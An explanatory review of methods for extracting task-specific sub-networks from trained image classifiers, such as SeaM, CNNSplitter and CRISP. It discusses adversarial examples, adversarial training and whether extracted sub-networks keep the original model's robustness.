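# Extracting task-specific sub-networks from trained classifiers, and whether they keep the original's robustness

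## Classifiers, masks and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "truck" or "fire". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose answers depend on thousands to billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Because training is expensive, developers often start with a network that someone else has trained, and often they need only a small part of what it can do. They can then set to zero the weights that the narrower task doesn't need and leave the rest unchanged, which produces a sub-network of the original model. Researchers know fairly well how to find such sub-networks, but disagree about how well the sub-networks withstand deliberate attempts to make them fail.

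### Layers, weights and masks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums alone (Iofinova, 2026, *On the Utility and Effects of Efficiency in Artificial Neural Networks*). The results become the inputs of the next layer. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's answer.

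A toy version of that last layer shows what a weight does. Suppose the earlier layers have measured three features of a picture, giving orange colour a value of 1, whiskers 2 and smoke 3. Features in real networks rarely have such simple names. The layer has two classes, so it has six weights, one for each pairing of a feature with a class.

| Class | Weight on orange | Weight on whiskers | Weight on smoke | Score for this picture |
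|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 − 2 + 9 = 9 |
| Cat | 1 | 4 | −2 | 1 + 8 − 6 = 3 |

The answer is "fire", and removing some weights doesn't change it. Multiplying the −1 by 0 raises the fire score to 11 and stops whiskers from affecting that score in any picture, but the answer is still "fire". Multiplying the 3 by 0 instead lowers the fire score to 0 and changes the answer to "cat".

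A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one per weight, that records which weights to keep. Multiplying the weights by the mask leaves those marked 1 unchanged and sets those marked 0 to zero. A mask that drops only the weight −1 keeps five of the six weights, a weight retention rate of 83%. Much of the literature uses sparsity instead, the fraction of weights removed, so a network at 90% sparsity has a retention rate of 10%.

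Unstructured pruning zeroes individual weights anywhere in the network. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or channels (a channel is the output of one filter in an image network), which in the toy layer would mean deleting the entire "cat" row. Iofinova describes a trade-off between the two. Structured pruning leaves a smaller table of numbers that ordinary hardware processes faster, but fewer weights can be removed before accuracy suffers. Unstructured pruning can remove more, but the hardware still multiplies by the zeros unless special software skips them. In *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used such software. They zeroed about 96% of the weights on average in one of their networks, and running time fell by 44%.

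### Ordinary pruning and extraction

Ordinary pruning reduces the number of weights in a network but keeps its task, so a network that sorted pictures into 100 classes still sorts them into 100 classes afterwards. *Adversarial pruning*, a survey of the field by Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2025), describes the classic method, which is to train the full network, apply a mask, and then train the surviving weights further to restore performance.

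Extraction changes the task as well. Qi and colleagues motivate it with a fire-alarm application whose developer calls a Google image-labelling service. The service chooses among about 20,000 labels, and the application raises an alarm if "fire" is among the top three. The developer needs only two answers, "fire" and "non-fire", but every request also uses the weights for all the other labels. Extraction would keep the weights relevant to fire and add a head, a small output layer trained to convert the original model's many scores into scores for those two answers.

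The example illustrates the waste better than it does the procedure, because customers of Google's service never hold its weights and so cannot mask them. Qi and colleagues experimented on networks that anyone can download. They took one trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small colour pictures, and cut it down to groups of five related classes. Each group is then a target problem. A gradient search finds the mask, and the kept weights do not change. Ordinary pruning can remove only weights that matter little to all 100 classes, whereas extraction can also remove weights that matter a great deal to the other 95.

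Sometimes the original model does not cover the target problem. Qi and colleagues describe a developer who wants to tell 200 kinds of bird apart and has a public network trained on 1,000 general classes, 59 of them birds. The developer has to fine-tune the kept weights, which means training them further on pictures from the target problem. This usually takes far less data than training from scratch, because much of what the network computes about edges, textures and shapes is also useful for the new classes.

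Qi and colleagues turned to extraction because fine-tuning a network can preserve its faults. If a developer fine-tunes the whole network on a small collection of bird pictures, the weights irrelevant to birds hardly change, so any faults in them remain. Anyone can download the public original, look for inputs that it gets wrong, and try them on the bird classifier. The defect inheritance rate is the share of those inputs that the bird classifier also gets wrong.

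### Adversarial examples and their budgets

Adversarial examples are inputs that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The change can be too small for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of a leading image network of the time by changing each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

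The perturbation budget, usually written ε, limits how much an attacker may change an image. In the most common version, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budget for small images is 8 of those steps, written 8/255. Other budgets limit the total change across the image. A model's robustness is always relative to a budget, because an attacker who could change the image without limit could defeat any classifier.

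Goodfellow and colleagues explained with simple arithmetic why such small changes are enough. A score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so if the attacker moves every input by ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, the score shifts by ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. In the toy layer, which has three inputs, an ε of 8/255 could move the fire score by at most 0.19. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and with an average weight of 0.1 the same ε moves a score by about 9.6, more than the six-point lead that "fire" had over "cat". Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects on the score mostly cancel out.

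To find the harmful direction in a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient. The loss L is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and its gradient with respect to the input tells the attacker, pixel by pixel, whether brightening or darkening would make it worse. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by the full budget at once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

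On handwritten digits, with a generous budget of a quarter of the brightness range, this method produced an error rate of 89.4% in a network that otherwise made very few mistakes. The method is fast, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that its inventors designed it for speed and not to find the best attack. An iterated version, projected gradient descent (PGD), is considerably stronger. It takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the picture back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

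Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack made against that same model. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with no attack. The attack needs to be named because robust accuracy depends heavily on it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested one network on CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection, at a budget of 8/255. The network's accuracy was 87.3% with no attack, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. Recent work therefore tends to report several attacks side by side. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for several attacks, including AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the reference test.

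That network did as well as it did because of adversarial training, the standard defence. At each round of training, the developer first attacks the current model and then adjusts the weights so that it classifies the attacked pictures correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over the weights θ: the average of [ the maximum, over allowed changes δ, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

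Here y is the correct class. The attacker solves the inner problem, and the developer solves the outer one. They also found that network size matters. Some small networks trained against PGD gave every picture the same class, although they could learn the task without attacks. This is a reason to worry about removing weights from a robust model, but not a decisive one, because a sub-network starts with weights learned by the full-size network.

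Robustness has improved since then, but robust models are still less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same 8/255 budget, with 93.6% clean accuracy. The average on CIFAR-100 was only 32.12%. Where Bunzel could find an ordinarily trained network of exactly the same design, the robust models trailed it in clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. A developer who has accepted this loss of accuracy for robustness has good reason to preserve that robustness when cutting the model down.

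### Transferred and fresh attacks

Adversarial examples often work on models other than the one the attacker used to make them. With an original model and a sub-network, there are four combinations, because an attacker can make examples on either model and use them against either one.

| Attacker makes the examples on | and tries them on | Kind of attack | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
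| Original model | Original model | Fresh | Robust accuracy of the original |
| Original model | Sub-network | Transferred | How many of the original's weaknesses carry over |
| Sub-network | Sub-network | Fresh | Robust accuracy of the sub-network |
| Sub-network | Original model | Transferred | Whether weaknesses found in the sub-network were already in the original |

A fresh attack assumes full access to the model under test, including its weights and mask, while a transferred attack assumes access only to a related model. The two can give very different results. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD. Its accuracy was 50.0% under the fresh attack, 64.2% on examples made with an independently trained copy, and 86.0% on examples made with a copy that had never had adversarial training. The last figure is barely below the network's clean accuracy, so that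 test alone would have suggested that it was almost immune.

A fresh attack must also be strong. In principle, it can never do worse than a transferred attack, because an attacker with full access could also use the transferred examples. But Goodfellow and colleagues found that their adversarially trained network had an error rate of 17.9% on fresh one-step examples and 19.6% on examples transferred from its undefended counterpart. One step was probably too crude to find all of the network's weaknesses.

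### The open question

Does a sub-network keep the original model's resistance to adversarial examples, and does it also keep the original's weaknesses?

Testing whether a sub-network keeps the original's resistance to adversarial examples requires new attacks on both models, and is worthwhile only if the original had some resistance. Ordinarily trained classifiers have very little. Mądry and colleagues found that a single-step attack reduced one such classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.2% to 6.4%. Both models must also choose among the same classes. An attacker can aim for only four wrong answers in a five-class sub-network, compared with 99 in the 100-class original, so robust accuracy could rise without any improvement in the weights.

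A sub-network may inherit weaknesses from any original model, robust or not, and the natural test is to try adversarial examples made for the original on the sub-network. A sub-network that resists all of these might still be fooled by new ones made for it directly. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) found something similar outside classification, in networks that control simulated robots. Pruning made these networks more resistant to generic disturbances, but some weaknesses to particular attacks remained.

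There are four competing views on whether a sub-network keeps the original classifier's robustness. The first is that removing weights removes vulnerabilities, because many of them lie in weights the target task doesn't need. The second is that the vulnerabilities remain, because they lie in the same weights that make the sub-network accurate. A third possibility is that pruning adds weaknesses the original model didn't have. A fourth is that robustness survives only if the mask search also optimizes for it, by evaluating candidate weights under attack as well as on clean images, which Piras and colleagues call adversarial pruning.

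## How the weights a task needs are found

The weights in a trained network aren't labelled by the classes they help recognize, and there are too many possible masks to try them all. A mask keeps or removes each weight, so a network with L weights has 2^L possible masks. A toy network of 15 weights has 32,768. For VGG16, a common image network with about 15 million weights in its CIFAR-10 version, the number of masks has more than four million digits. Every extraction method therefore relies on an indicator of a weight's usefulness that takes less computation, and the choice of indicator largely determines which weights are kept.

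### Searching with gradients

SeaM, an extraction tool by Qi and colleagues, starts with a mask of all ones, so the first candidate is the entire original model. It adds a head, a fully connected layer that takes all of the original model's class scores as inputs and has one output per target class. With 100 original classes and five target classes, the head has 500 weights, which SeaM sets randomly at first and trains together with the mask. The head can also use scores for classes outside the target problem. For example, a head that separates wolves from bears could learn that a high score for "fox" suggests a wolf.

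SeaM judges each candidate by a single number, the objective O:

O = cross-entropy + α × weight retention rate

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for classifiers. For one picture, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so it is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 0.69 when it is 0.5. The factor α sets how heavily the objective penalizes keeping weights. With α at 1, cutting the retention rate from 100% to 10% reduces the penalty by 0.9, so the objective falls as long as the average cross-entropy rises by less than that. The documentation for Qi and colleagues' code lists default values of α between 1 and 2, depending on the network and the target problem. It also gives an example for developers who will fine-tune the sub-network afterwards, in which α is 0.5 and the search stops once it has removed 60% of the weights.

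Gradient descent works by small changes, so it cannot directly adjust a mask entry, which must be either 0 or 1. SeaM therefore gives every weight a relevance score that can take any value. Weights with scores above zero get a mask entry of 1, and the others get a 0. The search changes only the scores and the head, so a weight that SeaM has cut can return later with its original value.

The threshold at zero makes the scores hard to train, because a small change in a score almost never changes the mask or the loss. Moving a score from 0.020 to 0.021, for example, leaves its mask entry at 1. The true gradient is zero on both sides of the threshold and undefined at the threshold itself, so an algorithm that relied on it would never change the scores.

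SeaM solves this problem with a standard technique called the straight-through estimator. The threshold applies as normal when the network computes its answer, but the algorithm skips it when computing gradients and uses the mask entry's gradient as the score's gradient. This is mathematically incorrect, but it lets small changes to the scores accumulate over many steps. If keeping a weight repeatedly lowers the loss, its score rises. If the weight makes little difference, the penalty on retention gradually lowers its score until it crosses zero.

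### One update by hand

Write s for a weight's relevance score, m for its mask entry and ξ for the step size. Each update is then

s′ = s − ξ × (∂(cross-entropy)/∂m + α/L)

The first term in the brackets is the loss gradient, which is negative when keeping the weight lowers the loss. The second term comes from the retention rate, the sum of the mask entries divided by L, so each entry contributes 1/L. In a network of four weights with α at 1, the penalty adds 0.25 to every weight's gradient. The table shows one update partway through a search, with a step size of 0.05 and invented scores and loss gradients.

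| Weight | Score before | Loss gradient | With penalty | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | −0.60 | −0.35 | 0.0375 | Stays |
| B | 0.005 | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.0050 | Cut |
| C | 0.030 | 0.40 | 0.65 | −0.0025 | Cut |
| D | −0.005 | −0.60 | −0.35 | 0.0125 | Returns |

Weight A is kept because it helps enough to outweigh the penalty. Weight B is cut because it helps only a little, by less than the 0.25 penalty for keeping it. Weight C is also cut because it hurts performance on the target problem, and its score would have fallen even without the penalty. An earlier update had cut weight D, but the current one restores it because the network now does worse without it. The retention rate falls from three weights in four to two in four.

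The network uses the product m × w, where w is the weight's value, so by the chain rule the loss gradient for m equals w times the loss gradient for that product. A weight's score therefore rises quickly if the weight is large and the loss is sensitive to it. Other methods use this product of weight and gradient in different ways.

### The size of the penalty

VGG16 on CIFAR-10 has 15.25 million weights, so with α at 1 the penalty in the published formula adds only about 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ to each gradient. At the documented step size for this network, 0.01, the penalty alone would need some 15 million updates to bring a score of 0.01 down to zero. But Qi and colleagues report that the network's retention rate fell quickly in the first 50 rounds of the search and that a round took about four seconds, so there was no time for millions of updates.

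Something else must be speeding up the cuts. The code may multiply the penalty by a constant, or it may use an optimizer that rescales every gradient to a similar size, as several common ones do. Or the loss gradients may cause most of the cuts. They also become small when a network has millions of weights, but not necessarily in proportion to 1/L. The documentation lists α and the step size for each network, but not how the penalty is scaled.

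The strength of the penalty affects which weights SeaM removes. If the penalty is strong, SeaM removes weights like B, which hardly matter to the target problem, but if it is negligible, SeaM removes mostly weights like C, which interfere with the right answer. The two groups could differ in how much they contribute to a network's weaknesses, so anyone explaining a sub-network's robustness by the weights it lost would need to know which group they came from.

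SeaM calculates cross-entropy on ordinary images from the target problem, and neither term in the objective involves an attack, so a weight that helps only on attacked images gains no score. A developer could calculate the same loss on attacked images instead, which is the idea behind the fourth view.

### Selecting by neuron activity

Before SeaM, most extraction methods examined neurons instead of weights. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, split a classifier into one module per class. To build the module for cats, they give the network its training pictures of cats and record the value of every neuron. If a neuron never rises above zero on any of them, they remove it along with all its connections. Removing it doesn't change the network's answers for those pictures, because it passes on only zeros.

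The remaining network tends to classify everything as a cat because it has lost the neurons that respond only to other classes, and with them the evidence against "cat". Pan and Rajan repair this by showing the network pictures of the other classes and restoring some of the neurons that respond. They use as many of these pictures as there were cat pictures, so with 200 classes and 1,000 cat pictures, they use five from each of the other 199 classes. They then average the output weights for all the other classes into a single "not a cat" output. Finally, they work backwards from the outputs and remove neurons that contribute only to "not a cat".

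Pan and Rajan's earlier method, from 2020, applied the activity test only to fully connected layers, where each connection has its own weight. Image networks rely on convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the picture to detect the same feature at every position. The kernel's output may be inactive for cats at one position but essential at another, and deleting its weights would remove both outputs. Their later method therefore keeps the weights and records the positions whose output should be zero.

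This makes the modules much less compact than SeaM's sub-networks. Qi and colleagues examined the published modules for ResNet20, a small image network, and found that a module had on average 18.6% fewer neurons than the original and kept every convolutional weight. SeaM removed about 89% of the weights from networks of the same design. The comparison is loose because the first figure is for neurons and the second is for weights, and the two tools worked on separately trained networks. The difference is still consistent with the rule, which keeps a neuron in the module even if it responds to only one cat picture out of thousands.

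Activity is also an indirect measure of usefulness. A neuron can respond strongly to cats but have almost no effect on the output because its weight in the next layer is close to zero, and the activity test would still keep it. The test also depends on the kind of neuron. Some networks use a logistic function, whose output always lies between 0 and 1, so a test that removes neurons with values at or below zero would never remove any. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) handles such neurons by discarding outliers, then comparing each neuron's average activity on examples of the chosen class with its average on other examples.

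*Slice-and-Pack* (Rao, Li and Li, 2025) also selects units (kernels or neurons) by activity, but first changes the network to make the selection easier. The method is intended for a market in trained models, where a community clinic might want to recognise common diseases that several specialist hospitals' models cover between them. For each layer and each class, it fine-tunes the layer with a penalty on the total activity the class produces, while keeping the network's overall output close to the original. This concentrates the class's activity in fewer units. The method then keeps the most active units, either all those above a threshold or a fixed fraction.

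When Rao and colleagues remove units from a layer, the next layer still needs those units' outputs, so they add a small linear layer that predicts the missing outputs from the remaining ones. They then merge it into the next layer so that it takes up no extra space. They also train each reduced layer on pictures of other classes, because classes share basic features such as edges and contours, and a developer may have only a few pictures of any one class. This produces one fragment for each class.

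Several fragments can be packed into one model by training an encoder, a layer that compresses their combined outputs into a shorter list of numbers. During training, a separate decoder for each fragment reconstructs that fragment's output from the list, which discourages the encoder from discarding what any class needs. The fragments don't change at this stage, so a customer can swap one for another and retrain only the small layers around them.

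Rao and colleagues retrain the units they keep, so the resulting fragment is not strictly a sub-network of the original. Retraining may add weaknesses or remove them. Tests on such fragments would therefore provide little evidence about whether masking alone preserves robustness.

### Testing whole groups of kernels

Another option is to try candidate masks and measure their accuracy. *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) does this with a tool called CNNSplitter, which keeps or removes entire kernels. The paper's version of VGG16 has 4,224 kernels. That is far fewer than 15 million weights, but it still allows 2^4224 masks for each class.

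Sorting each layer's kernels into groups and giving each group one mask entry reduces the number of entries. Layers with fewer than 256 kernels get 10 groups, and the others get 100. Kernels are grouped by how strongly they respond to the class, so that each group contains kernels of similar importance. Random groups would mix essential kernels with useless ones, and the search could not separate them.

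A genetic algorithm then searches for good masks. It starts with a population of candidate masks for each class, keeps the best, swaps parts between them, flips a few entries at random, and repeats. Because some layers tolerate cuts much better than others, the starting masks drop between 50% and 90% of a layer if removing 90% of its kernels lowers accuracy only slightly, and between 10% and 50% otherwise.

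CNNSplitter scores each candidate as part of a full set of modules, one per class, which together answer the original problem:

fitness = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × difference

The difference term is the average Jaccard distance between modules. The distance between two modules is the fraction of their combined kernels that they don't share. If one module contains kernels 1, 2 and 3 and another contains 2, 3 and 4, the distance is 2/4, or 0.5. With w at 0.9, a set of modules with 88% accuracy and an average distance of 0.5 scores 0.842. If every module contains the entire network, the average distance is zero, so the set scores only 0.81 even with 90% accuracy.

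Measured accuracy is the most direct evidence of usefulness that any of these methods uses, but CNNSplitter can apply it only to groups of kernels, which it forms by activity. The difference term also penalizes modules that share kernels, even when two classes depend on the same edge detector. The genetic algorithm gets little information from each test, because the test scores a whole candidate without identifying which kernels were responsible for the result.

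Gradients supply that missing information, and the same researchers later built a gradient version, GradSplitter. It works much as SeaM does. It gives every kernel a score, applies a threshold at zero and uses a straight-through estimator, with gradients limited to the range from −1 to 1. It trains the modules for all the classes together and penalises the percentage of kernels they keep. Since it masks thousands of kernels instead of millions of weights, the penalty on each kernel is much larger than SeaM's formula would give.

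A network that has only the kernels needed for cats gives "cat" the highest score whatever the picture shows, so its raw score can't show whether the picture contains a cat. GradSplitter's head therefore learns to turn the full list of scores into a probability that it does. The head's weights are random at first, which makes the gradients that pass through it unreliable for judging which kernels matter, so GradSplitter trains only the heads for the first few epochs (passes through the data). Later it periodically switches off the penalty to let accuracy recover. The modules kept 36.9% of the kernels on average, and a model composed of all of them was 0.58% less accurate than the original. GradSplitter kept 19.9% fewer kernels than CNNSplitter and lost less accuracy.

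### One mask per class

SeaM's search has to run again whenever the target problem changes. Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021), in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, designed a method for developers whose list of classes changes often. They train one mask for each class of the original model and store the masks. A developer who needs five classes combines their masks without further training, keeping every weight that at least one of the five keeps. To classify a picture, the combined model applies each mask in turn and chooses the class whose module gives the highest confidence that the picture belongs to it.

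To find the masks, the method gives each weight a score and keeps a fixed share with the highest scores, such as the top 10%. The developer sets this share directly instead of balancing a penalty against the loss. But because the share is fixed, the method can't show that one class needs 3% of the weights and another 20%. A small extra layer, which works like a head, turns the original classifier's output scores into "this class" or "not this class".

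The size of the combined model depends on how far the masks overlap. Suppose that each of five masks keeps 10% of the weights. If they all keep the same ones, the union also has a retention rate of 10%. If they have none in common, it reaches 50%. Kingetsu and colleagues therefore start all the masks from the same initial scores and add a term to the loss that pulls each weight's score towards its average across all the classes in the previous epoch:

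loss = cross-entropy + α × average of |score − average score for that weight|^p

The exponent p sets how heavily the term penalises large deviations. This method favours similar modules, whereas CNNSplitter favours different ones. Both can give accurate results because a large network often has several ways to recognise the same class, so there may be no single set of weights that a task "needs". The search picks one of several adequate sets, which could differ in how well they resist attacks.

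Training each mask separately also has a drawback, because a module for cats learns to tell cats from every other class in the original, including those the developer will never use. If the target problem contains only cats and trucks, a mask trained on just those two could drop much of the detail that separates cats from dogs. SeaM can drop such detail because it trains on the target problem as a whole.

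The scoring technique comes from research on untrained networks. Kingetsu and colleagues recount that earlier researchers found that a suitable mask can make a network of random weights classify pictures accurately without changing any of the weights. Choosing which weights to keep can therefore partly replace adjusting them through training. The same is true of a mask search on a trained network, so the sub-network may reach its answers differently from the original even though its weights are unchanged. This is one reason to test a sub-network directly instead of assuming that it inherits the original's behaviour.

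### Gradients as importance scores

Some methods use gradients to rank the parts of a network and then cut those at the bottom of the ranking. Aggarwal, Binici and Mitra (2023), in *CRISP*, rank individual weights for a user who meets only a few of the original model's classes. They average the gradient of the loss over pictures of those classes and multiply it by the weight:

importance = | average gradient × weight |

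The formula estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. SeaM adjusts its scores using the same product, but CRISP ignores the sign. Suppose the product is −0.6 for one weight and 0.6 for another. Removing the first would raise the loss and removing the second would lower it, but CRISP rates them as equally important and keeps both. SeaM would raise the score of the first and lower that of the second. Because CRISP removes only the weights with little effect on the loss, it tends to keep weights that raise it.

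The estimate also assumes that the other weights stay unchanged. If two weights serve the same function, removing either one has little effect, so both look dispensable even though removing both would have a large effect. Aggarwal and colleagues guard against this by pruning in several rounds, recalculating the importance each time and fine-tuning in between. They also use a straight-through estimator so that weights removed early can be restored.

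Hardware further limits which weights CRISP can remove. Some graphics chips run faster if exactly two of every four consecutive weights are zero, so CRISP prunes in patterns of this kind. It then removes whole blocks of between 16 × 16 and 64 × 64 weights, choosing those with the lowest total importance and taking the same number from each row of blocks. This can remove an important weight if the rest of its block is unimportant. The resulting model runs efficiently without the sparse-weight software that SeaM's scattered zeros require. As with Slice-and-Pack, though, fine-tuning changes the remaining weights, so any change in robustness could come from either the pruning or the fine-tuning.

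In *CNN LEGO*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2022) rank channels by their importance to the chosen class. For each channel, they calculate how the probability of the class would change if the channel's values rose slightly, and add up the positive results. They treat channels with high totals as critical and keep the kernels that produce them. In the next layer, they keep only the parts of each kernel that take those channels as input.

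Because this rule counts only positive effects, it undervalues evidence against a class. In the toy layer from the previous section, whiskers had a weight of −1 for "fire", and the rule would ignore how that feature helps to rule fire out. This omission may explain why the extracted networks sometimes did badly at first. Hu and colleagues took three classes from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on them fell from 93.8% to 42.3%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. One epoch of fine-tuning brought it back to 93.8%. With VGG16, accuracy fell less, from 94.1% to 79.4%, and fine-tuning raised it to 97.0%. The selected kernels evidently held most of what the task required, but they didn't work well together until further training adjusted them. SeaM's head and mask adjust to each other during the search, which may be why it can leave the kept weights unchanged.

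A later version of this work, *Model LEGO*, introduces a measure called relative contribution and uses it to locate the components for a given task. Like its predecessor, it aims to assemble components from trained networks into new models without training.

### Training a model for later extraction

All these methods start from networks that were not trained to be taken apart. In such a network, one kernel may serve dozens of classes, so a cut that suits one class can damage another. *Modularizing while Training* (2024), by Qi, Sun and colleagues, the group behind SeaM, argues that this is why decomposing finished models takes so much computation and reduces accuracy. It proposes building in the separation from the start of training by adding two terms to the loss, based on the software engineering concepts of cohesion and coupling. Cohesion is high when images of the same class use the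 same part of the network, and coupling is low when different classes use different parts.

In *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024) pursue the same goal by shaping the activity of neurons during training, whereas Pan and Rajan use the activity of neurons in a network that is already trained. If training has made each class activate its own group of neurons, activity is a much better guide to what a developer can remove.

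*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) chooses which neurons to use without class labels. It divides a layer's neurons into blocks, for example of equal width, and passes on only the output of the block that responds most strongly to the input. An extra loss term spreads the inputs across the blocks so that the same block isn't chosen every time. Because the choice doesn't depend on class labels, a block may come to specialise in something that cuts across classes, such as a texture or a background. A developer could still find out which blocks the target classes use and remove the others, but the blocks would not necessarily match those classes.

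Only someone who controls the original training can use these techniques. A developer who downloads a public network, the case SeaM addresses, has to work with whatever mixture of shared and separate weights ordinary training produced.

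## How accuracy changes as fewer weights are kept

SeaM typically removes about 90% of a model's weights, and the remaining sub-networks are on average more accurate on the target problem than the original model. Other methods have also removed most of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. SeaM's gain in accuracy is harder to interpret, because much of it seems to depend on how the original model is scored.

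### SeaM's results

Qi and colleagues started from five trained networks: VGG16 and ResNet20, each in a CIFAR-10 and a CIFAR-100 version, and ResNet50, a larger network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In one type of target problem, the sub-network only has to decide whether a picture belongs to a chosen class. They searched for a sub-network for every class of the four CIFAR networks, which produced 220, but left out ResNet50 because it would have required 1,000 searches. In the other type, the sub-network has to tell apart the classes in a superclass, which is a group of related classes. CIFAR-100 has 20 superclasses of five classes each, and a public grouping of ImageNet's classes supplied 64 more, with between 2 and 119 classes each, bringing the total to 304 sub-networks.

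| Original model | Target problem | Sub-networks | Weight retention rate | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of sub-network | Gain (points) | Fewer operations | Less running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | One class or not | 10 | 4.07% | 96.50% | 97.12% | 0.62 | 75.97% | 44.43% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | One class or not | 100 | 9.61% | 86.82% | 92.93% | 6.11 | 64.58% | 12.87% |
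| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | One class or not | 10 | 11.11% | 95.64% | 95.81% | 0.17 | 77.35% | 47.14% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | One class or not | 100 | 10.71% | 83.97% | 90.92% | 6.95 | 77.30% | 55.24% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | Superclass | 20 | 14.29% | 68.29% | 82.76% | 14.47 | 76.32% | 57.93% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Superclass | 64 | 10.84% | 78.83% | 85.63% | 6.80 | 76.75% | 36.83% |
| Mean of the six rows | | | 10.11% | | | 5.85 | 74.71% | 42.41% |

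The means weight each row equally, although some rows cover 10 sub-networks and others 100. Weighting by the number of sub-networks changes them only slightly, to a retention rate of 10.4% and a gain of 6.7 points. The retention rates for ResNet20 are less precise than they look because Qi and colleagues calculated them from counts rounded to the nearest 10,000 weights, and this network has only about 280,000. Where they report 10.71%, the true rate could be anything from about 9% to 13%.

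A sub-network needs few additional weights to handle more classes. A ResNet20 sub-network that distinguishes five classes keeps about 40,000 weights, compared with about 30,000 for one that recognizes a single class. Qi and colleagues suggest that classes share features, so many of the weights needed for another class are already in the sub-network.

Qi and colleagues also tracked two searches round by round. In the VGG16 search on CIFAR-10, the retention rate fell steeply for about 50 rounds, and accuracy stayed close to the original classifier's. In a five-class search on ResNet20, the steep fall lasted about 100 rounds, and accuracy started below the original's but later passed it. The researchers attribute the slow start to the smaller target dataset, which had 500 images, compared with 10,000 in the VGG16 search. The head's random starting weights probably also caused some of the early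 errors.

### Why accuracy can rise

Qi and colleagues think accuracy may rise because the search fits the network to the target problem, mainly by removing irrelevant weights. This is plausible, since some weights do interfere with the right answer. But the original model also chooses among more classes, so it has more ways to be wrong. Suppose it gives a picture of a wolf a score of 6 for "fox", 5 for "wolf" and 2 for "bear", and so wrongly answers "fox". If the target problem includes wolves and bears but not foxes, the same scores produce the right answer. Narrowing the choice like this can never reduce accuracy on pictures from the target classes, because a class with the highest of 100 scores also has the highest of any five that include it.

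The original network's results suggest that Qi and colleagues let it choose among all 100 classes, not just the five in each superclass. The 20 superclasses together cover CIFAR-100 exactly once, and ResNet20's average accuracy on them, 68.29%, is about what such a network scores on the ordinary 100-class test. *CATRO* (Hu, Che and colleagues, 2021) reports 69.6% for one on that test. Networks usually do much better when choosing among only five classes. *CATRO* also reports that a slightly larger network, ResNet-32, scored about 72% on all 100 classes and 93.2% on a set of five, though those five were probably easier to tell apart than the members of a superclass.

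The single-class results fit the same interpretation. If ResNet20 recognizes 68.29% of the pictures in each class and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other 99 classes, it wrongly assigns about 0.3% of pictures from other classes to any given class. On a test with equal numbers of pictures from inside and outside the class, its accuracy would be the average of 68.3% and 99.7%, or 84.0%. Qi and colleagues report 83.97%. The same calculation works for CIFAR-10. The networks came from the public collection *pytorch cifar models*, which lists ResNet20 at 92.60% on the ten-class test. This implies about 95.9% on the single-class problems, close to the reported 95.64%.

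On the single-class problems, the CIFAR-100 original misses almost a third of the pictures it should accept but rarely accepts one it should reject. A head can correct this imbalance without removing any weights, by requiring less evidence for a "yes". The CIFAR-10 original misses only about 7%, so there is much less to correct, and the gain was 0.17 points, compared with 6.95 for CIFAR-100. ResNet20 kept about 11% of its weights in both cases, so the gain doesn't depend only on how many weights the search removes. These results don't rule out interference, because a network with 100 classes may also have more weights that interfere with any one of them.

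A direct test of whether removing weights improves accuracy would be to keep every weight and train only the head, but Qi and colleagues report no such run. If the head alone reached 82.76% on the five-class problems, removing weights would have added nothing to accuracy. If it scored well below that, the mask would account for the difference, though the gain might come from fitting the mask to target data rather than from keeping fewer weights.

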